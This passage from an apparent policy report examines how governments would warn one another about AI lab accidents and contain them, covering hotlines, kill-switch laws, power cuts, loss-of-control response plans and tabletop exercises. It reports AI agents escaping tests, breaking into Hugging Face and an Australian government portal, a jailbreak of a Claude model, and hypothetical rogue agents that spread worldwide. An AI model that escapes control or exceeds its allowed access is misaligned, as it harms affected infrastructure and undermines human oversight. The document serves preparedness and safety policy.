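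The hotlines that worked had people on duty with permission to reply, and they carried routine messages between crises. The nuclear cases are an imperfect guide, though, because Washington and Moscow each knew that a misunderstanding could destroy them, so both had a strong reason to answer. Most AI accidents will look much less frightening at first.

### Would a warning be believed?

If an AI agent escaped from a test at a Chinese lab and started breaking into American water companies, American defenders would see an intrusion from China into critical infrastructure. The Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University warns that with so much mistrust, a government could easily mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for a deliberate act. If a Chinese official then said it was an accident, the Americans would have little reason to believe it, because a government that had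 ordered the attack would say the same thing.

The message is more credible if the Americans can check it. It could list the network addresses the agent is using, including some the Americans haven't found yet, and say when the lab expects to have shut the agent down. If the addresses match the water companies' logs and the traffic stops on time, the Americans have more reason to believe the explanation. This wouldn't prove it, because a spy service could stop an operation once it had what it wanted and blame a runaway agent. The receiving government should therefore block the intruder first and decide about intent later.

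An agreed message format would make such a warning quicker to write and easier to check. The first message might need only the following:

- when the incident began and when the sender discovered it
- what kind of system is involved, and whether its developer can stop it
- network addresses or software flaws the receiver should look for
- what the sender asks the receiver to do, or not to do
- when the next message will come

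A warning about an escaped AI agent need not reveal how a lab trains its models, but officials may object that it would show what an unreleased model can do. The sender can leave out how the agent escaped until engineers have fixed the weakness. Unrepaired software flaws are harder to leave out because the warning may be useless without them. A government might prefer to tell the software's maker first and warn the other country when a repair is ready.

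False warnings are a different risk. If a channel is used only for rare emergencies, the people who run it get no practice at judging what arrives, so the first alarm will cause either panic or disbelief. Regular low-level messages would give them that practice. The two sides could exchange notes on incidents that are already public, such as Anthropic's disclosures, and see whether their officials understand them in the same way. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), of the Institute for Security and Technology, argue for this kind of contact in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*.

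Technical contacts would help too, since diplomats may not know whether a list of addresses is plausible. MacCarthy and Schonander argue that delegations to the AI dialogue should pair senior officials with technical experts, and they partly blame the failure of the 2024 Geneva talks on the lack of this pairing. The same pairing would suit the channel, because an engineer could check the details while an official found out what to reply.

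No format can make a government respond. In October 2016 the United States used the nuclear risk reduction line to warn Moscow against interfering in the American election. Russia confirmed receiving the message but, according to American officials, did not answer until after the election, when it denied the accusation. A rule that each side must confirm receipt within, say, 30 minutes would at least let the sender know that a warning had arrived, even if the other government had not yet decided what to do about it. The duty officer could send the confirmation without political approval, which might avoid the delay that has affected calls to Beijing.

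### Wider arrangements

Outside the US-China channel, governments have agreed much more about how companies should report AI incidents than about how governments should warn each other.

The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, adopted a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in October 2023 as part of its Hiroshima AI Process. In February 2025 the OECD launched a reporting framework for the code. Companies fill in a questionnaire about how they follow the code, including how they manage incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers. Because the answers describe procedures, a foreign government can learn from them whether a lab claims to have an emergency team, but not whether that team is currently responding to an accident.

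The OECD also tracks AI incidents through news stories, though this method cannot detect a lab accident before journalists report it. In 2025 it published a common format for incident reports with 29 criteria, which governments and others can use voluntarily. The format would be far too long for a first warning, but two governments could use its definitions instead of negotiating their own.

Under the European Union's NIS2 directive, when a significant cyber incident concerns two or more member states, the authorities that learn of it must inform the other affected members and the EU's cybersecurity agency without undue delay. If an out-of-control AI agent disabled payment systems in Belgium and the Netherlands, for example, the Belgian authorities would be legally required to tell the Dutch what they knew. The duty applies whether or not anyone has realised that AI was involved, which helps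 because the cause is so hard to identify.

The EU's AI Act also requires national authorities to immediately notify the European Commission of any serious incident with a high-risk AI system. But most lab accidents would fall under Article 55 of the Act, which does not require the AI Office to forward a lab's report to all 27 governments. The EU's rule for a stolen model that has not hurt anyone yet is therefore weaker than its rule for an attack that is already hurting two members.

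The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Countries that join the treaty must, "as appropriate", exchange useful information about AI's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, including risks that arise in research. A lawyer could argue that this covers a dangerous lab accident. But "as appropriate" leaves the decision to each government, and the treaty has no deadline for sharing information and no emergency contacts.

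The UN has created two bodies for AI, a scientific panel that assesses evidence and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance where governments meet to talk. Ma (2025), in *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*, welcomed both for China as platforms for communication and consensus. Neither body receives warnings of accidents. The UN's directory of diplomatic and technical contacts for cyber incidents may be more useful. It has run since 2024, and more than 100 states have contributed names. States use it voluntarily, but a government with urgent news about an escaped agent could at least find out whom to call.

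| Arrangement | Who gives information to whom | Must governments warn each other? |
|---|---|---|
| US-China channel | Each government to the other | No published duty |
| G7 Hiroshima reporting framework | Companies to the public, through the OECD | No |
| OECD incident work | News stories and voluntary reports to anyone interested | No |
| EU NIS2 directive | National authorities to other affected members | Yes, for significant cyber incidents |
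| EU AI Act | National authorities to the Commission | Yes, to the Commission, for high-risk systems |
| Council of Europe treaty | Members to each other | Only "as appropriate" |
| UN contact directory | Any state to any other | No |

### Building on the crisis arrangements that already exist

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, Chatham House, March 2026) doubts that any of these bodies could handle a global AI crisis. It argues that international institutions lack enforcement powers, speed and technical skill, and that the US and China put national advantage ahead of cooperation. Rapid progress may therefore come only after a crisis makes inaction too damaging. The paper cites three earlier shocks that led governments to strengthen their defences: Chernobyl, the financial crash of 2007–08, and WannaCry, malicious software that spread around the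 world in 2017.

Their case studies suggest that reforms after a crisis work best when governments can build on existing institutions, experts and monitoring. They want governments to adapt these arrangements to AI before anything happens. AI security institutes, which now mostly test models and advise, would get a formal role in crisis response, with funding and predefined conditions for when they step in. Diplomats would build back-channels like the Cold War "red phones", and technical experts would have networks modelled on those that cybersecurity agencies use. Frontier labs would share more with governments and add crisis coordination to their industry bodies. Governments would also draft treaties in advance, in separate parts, so that they could quickly adopt the parts they needed.

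The expert networks are probably the most valuable part for warnings. Cyber response teams in rival countries already exchange technical details that their foreign ministries would take days to approve. Giving the AI institutes a crisis role would also help settle who staffs a channel. An institute that has tested a country's leading models can judge a foreign warning better than a general duty officer can. The British institute would need more than a new mandate to take on this role, because its own accident in 2026 stopped much of its testing for weeks.

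The broader theory is harder to assess. Wilkinson and colleagues acknowledge that crises don't reliably produce good governance, but they chose crises that led to new rules or offered lessons, and nobody has counted the ones that changed nothing. The theory gets some support from 2026, when the two governments agreed on a channel about ten weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. But Trump and Xi had already agreed in May to talk about AI, and the break-in was more an embarrassment than a crisis. A promise this small may have required less of a shock than the paper suggests.

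### Should warnings be compulsory?

Presidents Trump and Xi disagree about AI regulation in general. In Shenzhen, Trump warned that it could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had already told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI.

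China supports UN processes and wants countries to have an equal part in decisions, but Wilkinson and colleagues say it cannot accept checks that would give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training methods. China may therefore favour international rules as long as they don't include inspections of its labs.

In September 2025, more than 200 scientists, former politicians and others signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, asking governments to agree on enforceable limits by the end of 2026. Governments are about to miss that deadline. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has also called for stricter regulation and argued that it would require cooperation between the US and China, although he wants to prevent China from becoming the dominant AI power. Trump at first dismissed fears of human extinction from AI as a conspiracy to help China, ChinaTechNews reports, and Chinese state media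 accused Amodei of fearmongering to help the United States.

The argument for a binding duty to warn is that governments are most likely to withhold voluntary warnings when they matter most, as past nuclear accidents and epidemics suggest. A duty also lets the official on shift send a warning because the rules require it, without having to persuade a minister that it is worth the embarrassment.

MacCarthy and Schonander prefer a modest exchange of technical practice to anything like an arms-control deal. Formal negotiations would be slow, and each side would use them to seek an advantage. A binding duty would also be easy to break in secret without inspections, which both countries would probably find unacceptable.

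These objections are much stronger against limits on AI development than against a duty to warn. A duty to warn doesn't stop a lab from building anything, so a government that rejects global regulation can still accept it. The 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents needed no inspectors, and two governments with far worse relations than today's signed it while still building missiles. For AI, a duty alone would not be enough, because the affected state may never find out that the host state kept silent. But the United States itself proposed the channel, and changing "may notify" to "will notify" for a short list of extreme accidents would be a small further step.

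### How would other countries hear?

The September texts mention only the United States and China. If an American lab's agent attacked computers in Brazil, the texts would not require either government to tell Brazil. If China received a warning about the attack, it might think it was obliged to keep the warning confidential.

American tests have already affected other countries. According to ChinaTechNews, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal in June 2026, and an earlier incident reportedly involved a German website. China was not the affected country in either case. Australia, as a close ally of the United States, would have a fair chance of hearing about an incident through intelligence or cyber agencies. A country that is a partner of neither the United States nor China would have to rely on someone thinking to warn it.

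Washington and Beijing could reduce this problem by adding one sentence to the channel's rules that lets the receiver pass on technical details, such as network addresses, unless the sender objects within about an hour. Response teams could then share the details without naming the lab. Chinese officials would find it hard to oppose this in principle, since they called for "equal participation, equal decision-making and equal benefits" in AI governance at the UN in September 2025, according to *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the United Nations High-level Meeting* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025).

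Both governments might still refuse, because a warning sent to 190 countries will leak, and criminals could then exploit the flaw it describes. They could share the technical details only with the likely targets, but they would have to identify those countries, perhaps without knowing which ones use the vulnerable software.

Smaller states can improve their chances of being warned without waiting for the channel's rules. They can keep their entry in the UN directory up to date and list a technical contact who answers at night. They can also ask the American and Chinese governments, separately, for a written promise to pass on any warning that concerns their networks. A group such as the African Union or the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) could make the request for all its members and run a shared duty desk, which would cost each member less and give the host state one number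 to call.

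## What could a government do once it is warned?

A warned government's options depend mostly on whether it hosts the lab. A host state can order the lab to shut down the model. An affected state can protect its own networks but has to ask others for nearly everything else. But host states have weaker powers than one might expect. The United States, which hosts the labs behind the 2026 accidents, has no federal law written for shutting down a dangerous model.

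### What a host state can order

A host state would first want the lab to stop the test or service that caused the accident. A lab that still controls its model can usually do this within minutes, so it is harder to make sure the lab doesn't restart too soon. In July OpenAI resumed its tests after tightening its controls, and agents were back on the internet by the next day. An order to wait until outside engineers had checked the new controls might have prevented the Hugging Face break-in.

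If the lab refuses to stop the model, or cannot, officials could go to the data centre where it runs. Disconnecting the building from the internet is usually better than cutting its power, because the machines keep running and investigators can still examine their memory. The host state should also order the lab to keep its logs, the exact version of the model and the relevant staff messages. Many companies delete old logs automatically, and affected states will need addresses from them.

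A host state can also require the lab's engineers to help other countries. This help matters most after someone steals a model, because the lab knows better than anyone what that model can do.

### The order that took Claude Fable offline

The US government has forced a frontier model offline once, over a security weakness rather than an accident. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a restricted version of its Mythos model. Within days, officials heard that researchers at Amazon and other companies had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get answers the model should refuse to give. When Anthropic did not immediately fix the weakness and disable access, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using the model, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

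The order was a letter requiring Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring its Fable and Mythos models, as the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains. It covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own non-citizen employees, so the company switched the models off for everyone, Fortune (2026) reported. The order took effect on 12 June and ended on 30 June, according to the tracking service Digital Policy Alert.

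A host state can therefore act within days, but an export order would be a poor tool for handling an accident. It limits who may use a model, so American staff could have gone on running a dangerous test. It could also have kept out foreign engineers the lab needed for a repair.

The order also affected other countries. Anthropic asked Amazon's cloud business to end access for "all users in all regions", according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*. The US did not publish the order, so foreign governments could not read it to find out whether their own systems were in danger. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* had to infer the order's legal basis, most likely an export control law from 2018. Hogg (2026), in *Anthropic's AI shutdown and the risk to Canada's data centres*,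 described Washington's ability to shut off AI models as an investment risk for Canadian provinces.

A host state that orders a model shut down should warn other governments about the shutdown itself. A foreign hospital that relies on the model may need only an hour's notice to switch to another system.

CNAS wants a standing process to replace such improvised orders. Officials would judge a jailbreak by how many kinds of request it works on, whether it works in long tasks as well as single replies, how many people can use it, and how dangerous the material it unlocks is. They could then repair the weakness, limit access to users with a verified identity, or cut off the public. A similar range of responses would help with accidents, since a small fault in a widely used model rarely justifies a complete shutdown.

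### Off switches and power cuts

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown in an emergency. The Secretary would first consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, and companies would have to preserve forensic records, according to *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models* (Stan, 2026). The power would apply after incidents such as a loss of control, or unintended behaviour by a model that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage, according to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*. How much the bill would help other affected countries depends largely on whether deaths and damage abroad count towards those figures.

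Roll Call (2026) reported that a company could be fined up to $20 million a day for defying a shutdown order. But an off switch would not work on a stolen copy, whatever the penalty.

When a developer cannot stop a model, cutting off the electricity sounds like the obvious answer. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, concluded that American officials could not do this quickly within the law. Their white paper from Brown University sets out six steps, in order of increasing cost:

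1. The developer monitors the model and detects the problem.
2. The developer or cloud company disconnects the model from the network and cancels its passwords.
3. The developer shuts down the model.
4. The data centre's operator shuts down the building.
5. Network companies disconnect the building under compulsion.
6. The utility, the grid operator or the government cuts the building off from the electricity grid.

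Private companies control nearly all of these steps. If they refuse to act, the government would realistically have to go to court, which takes time. Even a successful order to cut the grid connection might achieve little, because data centres have backup power. In two recent events, backup power kept data centres running after they lost their connection.

Colgan and colleagues mainly consider a moderately dangerous system running on hardware that investigators can identify. They think officials might quickly disregard the legal obstacles in a much larger emergency. A foreign government that asks the US government to shut down a system in a smaller emergency will probably have to wait for a judge.

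### What an affected state can do

An affected state can protect its own networks without anyone's permission. It can tell hospitals, banks and power companies which software flaw to patch and which internet addresses to block. But a warning helps only if these organisations can act on it. In March 2017, Microsoft released a patch for the flaw that the WannaCry attack exploited two months later. Many British hospitals had not installed it, and the health service in England had to cancel an estimated 19,000 appointments. Governments should find out in advance which organisations cannot install patches quickly, so that they can disconnect those organisations' systems instead.

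A government can also order internet providers to block traffic from abroad. If the model runs on a large cloud company's servers, the block may also cut off unrelated businesses that use the same addresses. Officials would need a way to lift a mistaken block within minutes.

If the danger comes from a service that people use openly, the government can suspend it. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and the company withdrew ChatGPT from the country for about four weeks. The order concerned privacy, but it shows that a state without a frontier lab can use ordinary law to get a service withdrawn. It worked because OpenAI complied. A suspension also does not remove faulty code the service has already written.

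An affected state has stronger powers if the model is running on a server inside its borders. It can order the data centre to isolate the machine and preserve its contents, as a host state would.

Many countries would need outside help. Costa Rica declared a national emergency in May 2022, after criminals crippled dozens of computer systems in its ministries and agencies. It made the declaration under its general emergency law, so it did not have to classify the attack first. It received help from the United States, Spain and private companies. EU members can call on the EU's Cybersecurity Reserve, a group of private companies under contract to help with large incidents.

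The government also has to tell the public something, probably before it understands the accident. It can say which services have failed, what people should do and when it will give its next update. It should leave out software flaws that nobody has fixed yet and any guess about who is to blame.

### Matching the measures to the accident

| Accident | Host state | Affected state | What will remain |
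|---|---|---|---|
| A model acts on foreign computers | Halt the test; share the addresses it used and the passwords it took | Block the addresses, disconnect affected machines, replace passwords | Data the model has already copied |
| A thief takes model weights | Make the lab describe what the model can do and help trace the copy | Repair likely targets; isolate any local server running the copy | Copies that nobody has found |
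| A widely used service develops a fault | Order the lab to restore an earlier version | Suspend the service; check work that people did with the faulty version | Faulty programs and decisions already in use |

The host state can do the most about a faulty service and the least about stolen weights. After a theft, a warning therefore helps more than any government order that follows, because it gives likely targets time to repair their systems before the first attack.

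In the first case, the affected state can start responding before it knows whose model is responsible. CNAS's *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026) recounts that Hugging Face cancelled the stolen credentials and repaired the weaknesses, work it began before anyone had connected the intruder to OpenAI.

### A plan for loss of control

These measures are for cases in which somebody can still stop the model. Gruetzemacher's response plan from May 2026 covers cases in which stopping it is impossible or possible only at extreme cost. The plan treats adversarial loss of control, in which an AI system works against people, differently from accidental loss of control, which has systemic causes.

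For accidents, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers, which are automatic measures that people set up beforehand and can quickly reset. Stock exchanges already halt trading when prices fall too fast, and nuclear reactors shut down when a reading leaves the safe range. A circuit breaker is meant to separate systems that are triggering each other, and it should leave them disconnected if it fails.

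Against an adversarial system, a government needs to take deliberate steps of increasing strength, with more senior officials authorising each one. Each step stays in force until responders verify that the danger is gone. Circuit breakers are politically easy to install now because they resemble existing safety devices. The stronger measures need legal authority at the level of national security.

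Both kinds of response come in three classes, according to how much they disrupt essential infrastructure.

| Class | Steps against an adversarial system | Circuit breakers for an accidental case |
|---|---|---|
| 0: little disruption | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems, defensive AI | Automatic shut-offs and limits inside a company |
| 1: serious disruption | Cutting off networks and computing power, with other countries' help | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, dividing up the national network |
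| 2: widespread shutdown | Shutting down power and production despite catastrophic damage | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries |

The accidents of 2026 needed at most Class 0 measures. Gruetzemacher's examples for that class include an agent in a data centre that attacks outside systems through unknown software flaws until somebody detects it and shuts it down. A very similar incident happened at Hugging Face two months later.

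Class 0 fits poorly with his own definition of loss of control, though, because it includes events that developers can easily stop without outside help, which the definition excludes. Governments can still use the three classes as a scale of responses if they ignore the definition.

Containment may leave the AI system intact, so responders have to remove the threat before they reconnect anything. In an accident, this may be as simple as switching off the mechanism the agents used to coordinate. An adversarial system is much harder to remove with confidence. Gruetzemacher suggests restarting computers in a restricted "safe mode" so engineers can check them before they return to normal use.

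Containment does damage every day it continues, so a country that has shut down part of its network will want its shops and hospitals working again, even if engineers haven't finished their work. Stocks of food and medicine, and backup power for hospitals, make it easier to keep containment in place for as long as it is needed. They are also useful in floods and wars, so a government can justify buying them even if it doubts that loss of control will ever happen.

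When choosing a class of measure, officials would do better to compare the cost of a measure with the further damage it is likely to prevent, even though they can only estimate that damage. Gruetzemacher instead proposes using a stronger class once the incident has done about as much damage as the measure itself would cause. Suppose that dividing up a national network would cost $2 billion and stop an incident that has done $250 million of damage so far, with the total doubling every day. Officials who follow Gruetzemacher's rule would wait three days, until the damage reached $2 billion, and dividing the network would then add another $2 billion, for a total of $4 billion. If they acted at once, the total would be $2.25 billion.

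The plan also does not explain how to tell an adversarial case from an accidental one while it is happening, a gap Gruetzemacher acknowledges. Officials could start with circuit breakers in either case, since these are quick to reset, and use the pause to find out which it is.

### Measures of last resort

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a study for the American research organisation RAND, covers the most extreme case, in which an AI system has spread around the world and threatens people on a huge scale. It considers three things the United States might do alone and at short notice.

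| Option | Intended effect | Damage it would cause | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosions in space | Electromagnetic pulses disable electronics on the ground | Massive damage to power, communications and computing | Buildings shield equipment, and other states might see a nuclear attack and retaliate |
| Global internet shutdown | The AI can no longer spread or coordinate | Severe harm to finance, public safety, traffic control and essential industry | The internet has no central switch, and most of the connections are abroad |
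| Specialised AI tools | One tool would compete for computing power, another would find and remove the AI | Less than the other two, unless people lose control of the tools | Nobody has built and tested such tools |

The first two options are unrealistic. Vermeer estimates that covering a tenth of the world's land with strong electromagnetic pulses would take about 150 nuclear explosions. Physically shutting down the internet would mean disabling more than 1,000 exchange points and more than 600 undersea cables, and would still leave many private and satellite connections working.

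He concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable, and that governments should focus on prevention and on plans they agree on with other countries beforehand. Gruetzemacher reaches a similar view about cooperation, but he reviewed the study before publication, so the two views are not fully independent.

These options are a danger to most countries. A country with no part in the accident could lose its electricity or internet because the United States decided to act. This gives other governments a reason to discuss such measures with the United States now, even if they think the scenario is far-fetched.

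Vermeer mentions cutting power to a data centre as a less destructive alternative when responders know where the AI is running. Colgan and colleagues found that the US could not count on doing even that quickly, so fixing small measures like this one seems more urgent than studying the enormous ones.

### How prepared governments are

In July 2025, well before the accidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, Somani and colleagues examined preparedness for "loss of control" in a separate RAND report. They use the term more broadly than Gruetzemacher, to cover any case where human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results. They found that governments and companies had no common framework for analysing such risks. Detection relied on tests before release and on developers' own monitoring, with little independent checking.

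They warned that ordinary cyber defences, though essential, may not be enough, and that containment may fail if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone notices. They recommended that developers prepare fast, flexible containment measures and that governments help protect model weights. The labs themselves were slow to notice the 2026 accidents, which supports the warning about late detection.

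China has gone furthest in putting AI into its general emergency system. Its national emergency plan has covered AI security since February 2025. Zhang and colleagues explain that officials work through four phases under the country's Emergency Response Law: preparing, watching for early signs of trouble, responding, and rebuilding. The September 2025 guidelines for generative AI use the same sequence. Chinese officials could therefore respond to an AI accident with procedures they already know from floods and epidemics.

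But including AI in the plan does not give anyone a way to stop a model. Zhang and colleagues say that China's mechanisms for AI emergency preparedness are underdeveloped and that its rules mostly cover content and ordinary security. They recommend that developers commit in advance to safety measures for dangerous capabilities. Such commitments would help with the first two phases but do little for the response itself.

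In the United States, the main executive order on advanced models, from June 2026, asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess a model before release (Cameron, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, 2026). The arrangement is voluntary and gives the government no authority to block a launch, according to *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (Tech Times, 2026). By October the administration had a further framework, which *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls a de facto licensing system. The administration had not published the text, and it was unclear whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, a British or Australian institute might be unable to test a model it needs to warn its own country about.

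*Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a CNAS report by Egan, Michaels and Withers (2025), recommends that Washington write contingency plans for AI scenarios and update its cyber response manuals with the help of AI companies. It also recommends that American officials discuss real-time incident response with other countries, including adversaries. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main group of AI experts, would coordinate work on AI risks. By CNAS's count, the center's budget in July 2026 was roughly $10 million a year, compared with about $88 million for its British counterpart.

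The European Union has a clearer legal power over products. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and it can fine a provider that does not comply. This applies to American and Chinese models sold in Europe, so the EU has some of the power that a host state has over a faulty service. The power would not stop a test inside a lab in California. The Commission may also hold talks with the company first, and nobody has shown that the procedure could work overnight.

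In Britain, ministers could use the Civil Contingencies Act of 2004, which lets them make temporary regulations if an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, for example by disrupting communications, health services or supplies of money and food. The regulations last for up to 30 days, and lapse after seven unless Parliament approves them. These powers are broad enough for many AI accidents, but British governments have been reluctant to use them, and Britain passed a separate law for Covid-19. Britain might also need the powers for an accident at a lab on its own territory, because Google DeepMind is based in London. The AI Security Institute could advise ministers, but it is not a regulator and cannot order a lab to stop.

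### If the host state will not or cannot act

Suppose an agent from a foreign lab is disabling hospital computers, and the lab's government denies that anything is wrong. The affected state can still take any measure available to it within its own borders. It can also take unfriendly steps that break no legal duty, such as banning the lab's products or expelling diplomats. These steps may pressure the lab's government over weeks, but they won't stop the agent immediately.

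If the host state is willing but lacks the skill, it can consent to foreign help. Police forces have cooperated in a similar way against ordinary malicious software. In January 2021 police from eight countries took over the servers behind a criminal network called Emotet, and infected computers around the world later received a file that removed the software. A host state could consent to a similar operation against an escaped agent, limited to particular servers and a few days.

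A stolen model may be running in a neutral third country. Members of the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime maintain 24-hour contact points and can ask one another to preserve computer data for at least 60 days while the requesting country prepares a formal request. The convention deals with crimes, so it suits a theft better than an accident, and China is not a member.

Without consent, the law is much less helpful. If one state breaches a duty to another, the injured state may sometimes respond by breaking a duty it owes the first, which lawyers call a countermeasure. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility normally require the injured state to demand that the other stop and to offer to negotiate, although it may take urgent steps to preserve its rights. Its response must be proportionate and must not involve force.

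To hold a government legally responsible for an accident at a private lab, the affected state would have to show that the government had failed in a duty of its own, for example by ignoring an attack it knew about. States disagree about whether such a duty applies online. The affected state would also need good evidence of where the agent came from, because it would break the law itself if it blamed the wrong country. Participants in an exercise described in RAND's *Infinite Potential* concluded that they needed to attribute an attack before they could shape an international response.

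A state can plead necessity even if no one else has done anything wrong. In March 1967 the Liberian tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall, outside British waters, and began leaking oil. After other efforts failed, Britain bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil, and no state protested. The International Law Commission cites this case to explain when necessity can excuse an otherwise unlawful act. The act must be the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger, and it must not seriously harm another state's essential interests.

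An AI accident would rarely meet that test. If hospitals can escape the agent by going offline, entering a foreign server is not the only way to protect them, and the commission says this holds even if the lawful way costs more. The tanker also lay in international waters, whereas a data centre stands on another state's territory. The argument would be strongest if a system were about to cause many deaths, disconnection had failed and a small remote action could stop the system.

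States disagree on whether an affected state would need a legal excuse to shut down an AI agent on a foreign server. France says that another state can violate French sovereignty by penetrating French computer systems. Britain has argued that international law has no separate rule of sovereignty for cyber operations, only narrower prohibitions such as the one on intervening in another state's affairs. The shutdown might therefore be lawful in Britain's view but not in France's.

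Bombing or sabotaging the data centre would almost certainly be illegal. The UN Charter allows force in self-defence against an armed attack, and an accident at a company would be very hard to describe as one. The Security Council could authorise stronger measures, but the United States and China, the two leading host states, can each veto them.

The affected state can still prepare in two ways before an accident. It can practise running hospitals, payments and power without the connections it might have to cut. It can also ask host states to agree now to a short list of emergency steps, such as isolating a named server within an hour of a credible request. With a signed agreement, officials would not need to resolve legal questions during the attack.

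## Have governments tested their plans?

Governments have rehearsed for cyberattacks by people using AI, and some officials have played through scenarios in which AI agents run out of control. But no government appears to have practised warning another about an accident at an AI lab in any publicly reported exercise.

### RAND's game about an attack of unknown origin

The closest thing to a rehearsal for a lab accident is Robot Insurgency, a tabletop game that RAND ran four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. In a tabletop game, people hear about an imaginary crisis and discuss what to do, without touching any real systems. The participants played the senior officials who advise the US president on national security. Each session lasted two hours and needed no preparation.

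Fifty people took part, and none of them played a foreign government. Seventeen were current or former US government officials, seven of them senior enough for RAND to class as principals, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The mix varied between groups, from one official and eleven analysts in the third to only officials in the fourth.

In the first turn, the players learned that a huge cyberattack had hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Intelligence reports described similar attacks around the world, but nobody knew who was behind them. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, were spreading worldwide and had begun to take over factories. The agents did not communicate, and nobody knew their goals.

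In the first turn, the players' choices depended heavily on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they considered the incident an act of war and wanted to deter or pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI agent was responsible, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China while cooperating closely with it.

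The players did find some steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. But they said uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive responses. This gives a host state good reason to admit responsibility quickly after an accident, because a frightened government that hears nothing may guess wrong about who attacked it.

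In the second turn, all four groups wanted to attack the agents but did not know how. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. They also lacked much of what they needed to work with other countries:

- a quick way to tell who had built an AI agent, and whether its attack was an accident
- a back channel to China about rogue AI, which all four groups wanted
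- diplomatic plans that would work within days
- a way to shut down particular systems instead of all of them

One group pointed out that the agents would probably have compromised the world's telecommunications too, so leaders could not have trusted an ordinary phone call. A government that relies on email or a normal phone line for warnings could have the same problem. The channel the United States and China agreed to set up in September 2026 might eventually meet the second need on the list, but only if it runs on equipment the incident has not affected.

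The game is better evidence of what officials don't know than of what they would do. RAND does not report how many players favoured each option, and it made small changes to the scenario between runs. The organisers also removed the hardest problem by telling players in the second turn that AI agents were responsible. In a real accident, somebody would have to discover that and tell other governments. Because the scenario did not identify a lab behind the agents, players never had to ask a foreign government to make a lab cooperate.

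### What European officials found

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three similar games with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe developed them with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. In each game, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet members. Their government had funded and publicly backed FlowGPT, a fictional frontier model that criminals were now using for large-scale cyberattacks.

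In the second turn, a competitor's model appeared that was just as capable but had few safeguards and published weights. The government had some influence over FlowGPT's developer, but that didn't help against a model anyone could download. The scenario was about misuse, but a government would face much the same problem if someone stole a lab's best model and copied it widely.

The officials had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. They could not test the model independently and had to rely on its developer's possibly biased account of the risks. Restraining the developer would also have meant admitting their own failure and damaging a company they had supported. A host state would face similar pressure to say little after an accident at one of its labs.

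The officials discussed whether to share intelligence only with trusted allies or more widely, including with potential adversaries. This discussion was closer to practising a warning than anything in the American game, but it did not test whether anyone could reach the intended recipients. The officials thought that international cooperation was necessary but that negotiations were too slow to help during the crisis.

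Two of their conclusions would be useful to countries without a frontier lab. They found specific, practical information for the most exposed organisations more useful than broad warnings or silence. They also thought governments could use public funding and procurement to press developers for more information. A country that funds no lab still buys AI services, so it could require its suppliers to report accidents to it.

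### Drills by cyber agencies and response teams

Cyber agencies run much larger exercises, but AI is either absent from them or used by an attacker. More than 5,000 people took part in the EU's two-day exercise in June, according to Digital Watch's *Cyber Europe 2026 tests EU response to large-scale cyber crises* (2026). In the scenario, attacks on ports and railways stopped trains at borders. The crisis was international, but it did not begin with an accident at an AI lab.

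National response teams in Asia and the Pacific hold a yearly drill through a network called APCERT. The 2025 theme was "When Ransomware Meets Generative AI", according to Taiwan's team (TWCERT/CC, 2025). The August 2026 drill, held a month after the Hugging Face break-in, focused on attacks through software for managing computers remotely (TWCERT/CC, 2026).

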